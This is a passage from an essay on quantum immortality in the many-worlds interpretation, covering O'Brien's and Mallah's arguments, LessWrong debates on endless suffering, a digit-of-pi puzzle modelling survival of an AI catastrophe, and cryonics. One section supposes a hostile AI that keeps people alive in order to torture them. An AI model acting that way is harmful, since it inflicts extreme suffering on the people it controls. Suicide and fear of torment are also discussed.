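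Sebens's argument applies most clearly to slow deaths. A patient may live for months after the events that decide whether a tumour will kill her, and throughout that time she could be in a branch where it does or one where it doesn't. The argument is less complete before a split. Sebens leaves open whether she can assign a probability to survival then, because he needs only the odds just after branching.

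### What the ordinary view costs

O'Brien doubts that there is always a definite period between branching and death. Suppose a vacuum bubble formed five billion light years away and is about to arrive. If branching happens everywhere at once, people on Earth have been in a doomed branch for a very long time without knowing it. If branching spreads no faster than light, it reaches them together with the bubble, so the delay Sebens relies on doesn't exist. O'Brien notes that Sebens and Carroll themselves think there is no fact of the matter about which description is right.

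His larger complaint concerns personal identity. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already argued, in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, that the odds of survival depend on what happens to a person when she splits. She is certain to survive if she exists in every branch, but has only a 50% chance if she exists in just one of two equal branches. That certainty means only that she survives in at least one branch, which Papineau also accepts. Still, the comparison shows why someone who wants ordinary odds might prefer a view on which a person has just one future.

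The theory of identity that best supports ordinary odds comes from David Lewis, who also argued that believers in many-worlds should never expect to die. According to Lewis, two people who are exactly alike already exist before the split, and they go separate ways afterwards. Each can wonder which of the two she is, so it makes sense for her to assign a probability of 50% to being either one. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that the theory requires some further fact, beyond a person's body and mind, that makes her one of the two and not the other. Carroll rejects any such "mystical essence", and Wallace suspects that there is no fact of the matter.

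A believer in ordinary odds could do without Lewis's theory and say that rational people must care about all their future branches, including those in which they die. O'Brien also sees this as a drawback, because it adds a principle about values to an interpretation that many physicists like for its simplicity. He thinks Wallace's derivation doesn't supply the principle, since it starts from a list of outcomes that the person values, and the dispute is over whether oblivion belongs on that list. But the survivors-only rule is also an added principle, so it has the same drawback.

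O'Brien thinks that the two sides are often answering different questions. "What should I expect to happen?" covers every branch, and the unmodified Born rule answers it. "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" assumes that the person has a successor. He compares this second question to a woman asking what sort of home she could give a child if she had one, where the branches without a child are irrelevant. The distinction explains how someone can accept the Born rule and still expect to survive. But a person in a single world can also ask what she will experience if she survives, and nobody would use the answer to judge whether she will survive. Many-worlds guarantees that she survives in some branch, but it doesn't determine how much that branch should matter to her.

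The other problem concerns anthropic explanations, which appeal to the fact that people can only observe conditions in which they exist. Many physical constants seem fine-tuned, meaning that almost any significant change to them would have made life impossible. One explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers find themselves in one that permits life. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes don't explain why this one permits life. Papineau similarly argues that many-worlds guarantees that someone survives quantum suicide but makes it no more likely that *I* survive, so my survival is no evidence for many-worlds. O'Brien argues that the two objections either both succeed or both fail. This is awkward for Papineau, Carroll and Wallace, who have all shown some sympathy for anthropic explanations of fine-tuning.

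Even if O'Brien is right, the problem he raises is for a claim about what a survivor can learn from her past. Someone could give up that claim, accept that surviving 1,000 rounds would support many-worlds, and still expect the ordinary odds of dying in the next round. This is why O'Brien treats the questions about the past and the future separately. He concludes that the question about the future has no objective answer unless one accepts Lewis's view of identity or the extra principle about values.

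O'Brien then tries to break the tie with a story. A new kind of fusion reactor supplies nearly all the world's energy, and after twenty years physicists discover that the reactors should have been destroying everyone by vacuum decay every few minutes. They find no error in the theory and conclude that people are alive only because some branch always survives. Those who expect to die are terrified at first, but the world stays peaceful and prosperous, and nobody can stay that afraid for decades. Eventually most people expect to survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign that quantum immortality is the easier view to live with.

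The story is plausible as psychology, but it reflects only the survivors' view. Almost all of the measure that contained people when the reactors started now contains nobody, and a person deciding whether to switch them on might reasonably give that some weight. O'Brien replies that if there is no objective truth about what to expect, the survivors haven't made a mistake. Their calm also depends on nobody feeling or witnessing the deaths. People who had watched their neighbours sicken and fade for those twenty years would probably have shut the reactors down.

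## Quantum immortality on LessWrong: anthropic reasoning and fear of endless suffering

The survivors in O'Brien's story grow calm because their world stays pleasant, but quantum immortality has frightened people on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. One common reassurance is that if everybody lives forever, almost all of a person's life comes after age 120, so it would be odd for her to find herself at 35. This is anthropic reasoning, which is also used to explain fine-tuning.

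### Why am I not very old?

Tegmark had the same worry. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, quotes more of his web statement about gradual dying. Tegmark wrote that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect "to be the oldest guy on the planet", which would count heavily against many-worlds. He proposed gradual death as the flaw in the argument.

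Mallah's version of the argument is more formal. He applies the word "measure" to the amount of consciousness in a branch and adds it up over a lifetime. If m(t) is the total measure of a person's conscious successors at age t, her probability of finding herself younger than A is

∫₀ᴬ m(t) dt ÷ ∫₀^∞ m(t) dt

If m(t) never falls, the second integral is infinite and the probability is zero for any age A. A woman of 35 would then have observed something with zero probability, so she should reject the theory. Mallah concedes that if the theory were true, people in their ordinary lifespans would still exist and would all wrongly reject it. He accepts this error because its probability is zero, like that of choosing a real number between 0 and 10 at random and getting exactly π.

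His argument allows an endless life if its measure shrinks fast enough. Suppose the measure, m(t), stays at 1 until age 80 and then halves every year. All the years after 80 together add only 1.44 years' worth of measure, so the person has a 98% chance of finding herself under 80.

Many-worlds predicts that a person's measure declines over time, whether or not one accepts the survivors-only rule. The rule changes what a woman of 80 should expect at 81, but it adds no measure to the branches where she reaches that age. Mallah thinks that defenders are still committed to a constant measure m(t), because they must imagine a consciousness that follows one track at random and chooses only among tracks that continue. But defenders such as Turchin accept that measure declines. Their claim is about what comes next for someone who is conscious now, and typical ages don't settle that. A moment picked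 at random from the lives of everyone in a town is very unlikely to come from anybody's hundredth year, but this is no guide to whether a particular woman of 99 will reach 100.

Turchin answers a similar argument from the writer Paul Almond by pointing out that a person normally knows where she is in time, so she needn't treat the present as a random draw from her whole life. He makes an exception for brain damage that causes her to forget, which would cover many people who fade in the way Tegmark describes. Someone too confused to know her age is far more likely to be ill at 85 than to have improbably survived to 850.

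In *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?*, Furcas (2012) asked LessWrong about endless suffering. A user called Oligopsony replied with the typical-age argument, saying that the fact that Furcas wasn't already in "Quantum Hell" was evidence against any worrying form of quantum immortality. Oligopsony added that the argument also works against most other kinds of immortality. That is a reason to distrust it, because a healthy 35-year-old who knows nothing about medicine could use it to conclude that medicine will never greatly extend her life.

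Mallah also rejects gradual death as the reason people aren't immortal. He argues that a half-conscious person in one branch doesn't affect the alert people in another, who would be no better off if she had died abruptly. He imagines a gun that leaves its victims bleeding for several minutes, during which the experiment is obviously a bad idea. Once the victims have died, the survivors are in exactly the state they would have been in if the deaths had been instant. In his view, people are mortal because the measure of their fully conscious branches shrinks, regardless of how the other branches end.

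### Betting on a digit of π

The gap between what to expect and what to conclude afterwards causes more trouble in a puzzle suggested by the economist James Miller. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin describe a person who doesn't know the tenth digit of π and guesses it before going to bed, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Seven quantum coins are tossed while she sleeps. She lives if her guess was right or if all seven coins land heads. The chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. If neither happens, she dies without waking.

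Suppose she wakes. A right guess would have saved her whatever the coins did, which contributes 0.1. A wrong guess followed by seven heads contributes 0.9 × 1/128, or about 0.007. The probability that she guessed correctly is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.007) = 93.4%

One commenter noted that outsiders could check this. If many people tried the experiment with digits they didn't know, about 93% of those who woke would have guessed right.

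At ordinary odds, her high confidence on waking is not strange. She goes to bed with an 89% chance of dying, always after a wrong guess, and when she wakes that risk has passed. Averaged over waking and dying, her chance of being right is still 10%. Someone who is certain of waking has no deaths to include in the average. She knows that she will wake and then have good reason to be 93% sure of her guess. If she can already foresee a well-founded opinion, it seems that she should adopt it now. A wild guess about π would then become nearly certain because she will die if it is wrong.

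The puzzle depends on using a digit of π, because a wrong guess about π is wrong in every branch. If a quantum die replaced the digit, her guess would be right in some branches, and under the survivors-only rule she would mostly expect to find herself in one of them, as usual.

Miller and Turchin list three possible responses. She could stop estimating probabilities in such cases, or ignore quantum immortality. She could accept the conclusion, and with it a remarkable new method for predicting digits of π. Or she could suppose that events which will help her survive are already more likely in the world she sees, which they call the "future anthropic shadow". This last option applies only to matters of chance, such as the coins, and not to the digits of π.

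Turchin also considers a reply that follows each path separately. Her guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, in which case the coins are certain to save her, so she should expect to wake up and find seven heads. This seems to be the natural view for someone certain of surviving, because survival guaranteed either way can't be evidence about the digit. But if she still gives her guess only a 10% chance in the morning, she will bet badly, as the outsiders' records would show. If she switches to 93%, she has changed her mind because she survived, which she already knew would happen.

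Turchin himself objects that a person's probabilities would depend on her history in a way that no outside observer could measure. A commenter replied that history matters in ordinary cases too. If a coin toss decides whether someone draws from a bag with one red ball or a bag with 1,000 blue ones, the chance of red is one half, however many blue balls there are. This answers Turchin's objection well, but it doesn't help the person with the bets.

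The puzzle is meant to model surviving an AI catastrophe. The guess stands for a 10% chance that AI was never very dangerous, which would be true in every branch, and the coins stand for a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives a dangerous AI by luck. A pessimist who is certain of surviving then seems forced to become an optimist. Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who holds both beliefs must reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it, which could affect investments and reputations. For example, an investor who profits only if he survives would want to know whether he is likely to survive by luck or because AI was harmless.

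Turchin's example of a future anthropic shadow is a war over Taiwan, which would cut the supply of AI chips and slow development. He admits that he hasn't shown how later survival could affect which present a person finds herself in. Giving up the certainty of surviving is simpler. Someone who accepts the ordinary risk of death faces no paradox about π and has no new reason to think AI is safe. This counts against the survivors-only rule even if Tegmark is wrong about gradual death, because the sleeper in the puzzle does not die gradually.

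### From fading to torment

Tegmark found gradual dying reassuring, but Furcas used it to argue for Lewis's terrifying corollary. If a person always has a conscious successor, and dying is usually slow and often painful, she should apparently expect to deteriorate in pain for a very long time, perhaps forever.

A user called ArisKatsaris replied that if consciousness can persist in some infinitesimal state, it will already have lost the ability to suffer, to be bored or to feel time passing. Another user, TAG, warned against confusing a branch of tiny measure with a tiny amount of consciousness. A branch with a measure of one in a trillion could contain somebody who is wide awake and in agony. ArisKatsaris's reply therefore works only where the brain itself is failing.

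Turchin calls quantum immortality an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He takes the definition from a 2017 talk by the researcher Max Daniel, who described such suffering as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". One person's endless torment can fit this definition, because it sets no minimum number of victims and endless suffering would eventually exceed any finite total.

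But this counts every year in full, however small its measure. If the branches where she suffers lose half their measure each year, the weighted total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two years. A single world with the same odds would have the same expected suffering. Mitchell_Porter similarly told Furcas that if many-worlds respects the Born rule, the proportion of worlds with torment is the same as the vanishingly small probability of torment in a single-world theory. Turchin's classification therefore depends on the survivors-only rule, or on some other reason not to weight suffering by measure.

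Furcas reasoned that one should care most about the experiences one will actually have. Mestroyer argued against this. Suppose a person is being tortured right now in one branch out of an enormous number, and is well in all the others. If that branch hardly matters to her, it is hard to see why it should matter more once the healthy versions of her have died, since their deaths don't change anything for the one who is suffering.

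In Turchin's most alarming scenario, an AI keeps people alive in order to torture them. As ordinary survival becomes less likely, strange ways of surviving make up a larger share of the cases in which a person survives. Suppose the measure in which a very old body survives halves each year, and the hostile AI exists in one trillionth of the original measure. After 40 years the two kinds of survival have about the same measure, and after 50 years survival through the AI has about 1,000 times more. Turchin concludes that a hostile AI, although improbable, could be one of the most likely ways to survive almost forever in human form.

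The same arithmetic favours any other lasting form of survival. If a benevolent rescuer exists in one billionth of the measure and keeps people alive just as reliably, rescued people outnumber tortured ones by 1,000 to 1 at every age. Nobody knows the real ratio. Turchin hopes that most AIs able to reconstruct people would be benevolent. He also thinks that being trapped in a dying body for millennia is unlikely, because some stranger form of survival would replace it first.

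Tegmark's objection does little to rule out endless suffering under the hostile AI, since a machine that can maintain a brain can also keep it alert. The objection is more relevant to how a person would come under the AI's control. If her consciousness has already faded away, the AI would have to rebuild her mind, and she should expect to wake under its control only if a gap in consciousness doesn't matter.

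### A frightened reader's question

A reader of Turchin's article asked on LessWrong whether AI theorists took such scenarios seriously or whether Turchin had made them up. The reader planned to die naturally and described something close to a panic attack. One person in the discussion raised Tegmark's objection, asking whether consciousness would dissolve or whether "no iota" of it could be lost.

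The most detailed reply along Tegmark's lines came from a commenter who had once believed in the danger "on a gut level". The commenter argued that improbable luck needs to preserve only the few brain circuits required for conscious experience. Everything else should decay as usual. Strokes and nerve damage can remove other abilities without ending consciousness, so the ability to feel pain should eventually go too. The commenter expected the early stages to feel like going under anaesthesia without ever quite losing consciousness.

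This explains why fading should bring relief even if the last trace of awareness never disappears. The relief might not come soon, though, because nerve damage can also cause chronic pain, and a person might suffer for a long time before the relevant parts of her brain failed. The reply gives reason to think endless agony is unlikely, but an ordinary death could still be painful.

Another reply doesn't depend on gradual death. Its author supposed that a person will somehow be alive in a million years and asked which route would require the smallest miracle. Someone who barely survives being hit by a train needs another miracle to survive each year that follows. Medical rescue, or revival by some future technology, might need only one. If the injured person has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each year, then after nine years a rescue with a one in a billion chance becomes more likely than continued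 survival without it, provided that she is safe once rescued.

This deals well with the scenario of a person suspended forever at the point of death, for much the same reason that recovered patients came to dominate in the earlier example. It deals less well with deliberate torture, which also requires only one miracle if the torturer is reliable. When Turchin's article prompted a question about such "stable but improbable" worlds, he gave the example of a half-malicious AI that revives someone just to show her red fish for ten billion years. He called it a toy example and added that if friendly AIs have most of the measure, a friendly one will most likely do the reviving.

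People who expect to die at the ordinary odds need neither reply to answer the fear. The user wedrifid told Furcas to add up the amplitudes of the branches instead of counting them, and concluded that "We should expect to die." Vladimir_Nesov advised planning for the far likelier futures, because a person's choices affect those too until an improbable survival happens. If she finds herself in the improbable future, she can start worrying about it then.

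Participants who accept quantum immortality hold that suicide would offer no escape from endless suffering. On their view, a person who attempted it should expect to find herself alive, probably injured and worse off than before. Turchin calls the idea one of the strongest arguments against suicide and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. Those who reject quantum immortality think endless torment is no more likely than it would be in a single world.

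### The case for cryonics

Turchin recommends cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In his example, cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and a person's chance of living until 2100 without it is 1 in a million. If she signs up, the futures where she is alive in 2100 because she was revived outnumber those where she survived naturally by 1,000 to 1. Under the survivors-only rule, she should therefore be 99.9% sure that she will reach 2100 by being revived. Turchin gives quantum immortality a 50% chance of being true, so he puts her chance of successful revival at about 50%.

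That is a 500-fold improvement without any change to the freezing process. At ordinary odds, her chance is still 0.1%. Even under the rule, the result depends on her other ways of surviving. Turchin's 1 in a million leaves out new life-extension treatments. If these gave her a 1% chance of reaching 2100 in poor health, she would be a revived patient in only about 9% of the futures in which she survives.

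The argument also depends on the looser form of the rule, which allows gaps in consciousness, because the strict form would exclude the frozen patient as well as the dead one. Whoever revives her may not be kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, recommended cryonics to Furcas because it should connect a person's last moments to far more futures than improbable survival would, but he added "I hope."

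Yudkowsky was more worried about people who hadn't signed up for cryonics, partly because of gradual death. A dying mind might lose so much detail that it became indistinguishable from many others, and a rescuer could then save them only as a group. Cryonics would help only if it preserved the brain before most of the detail was lost, which is least likely for people with advanced dementia.
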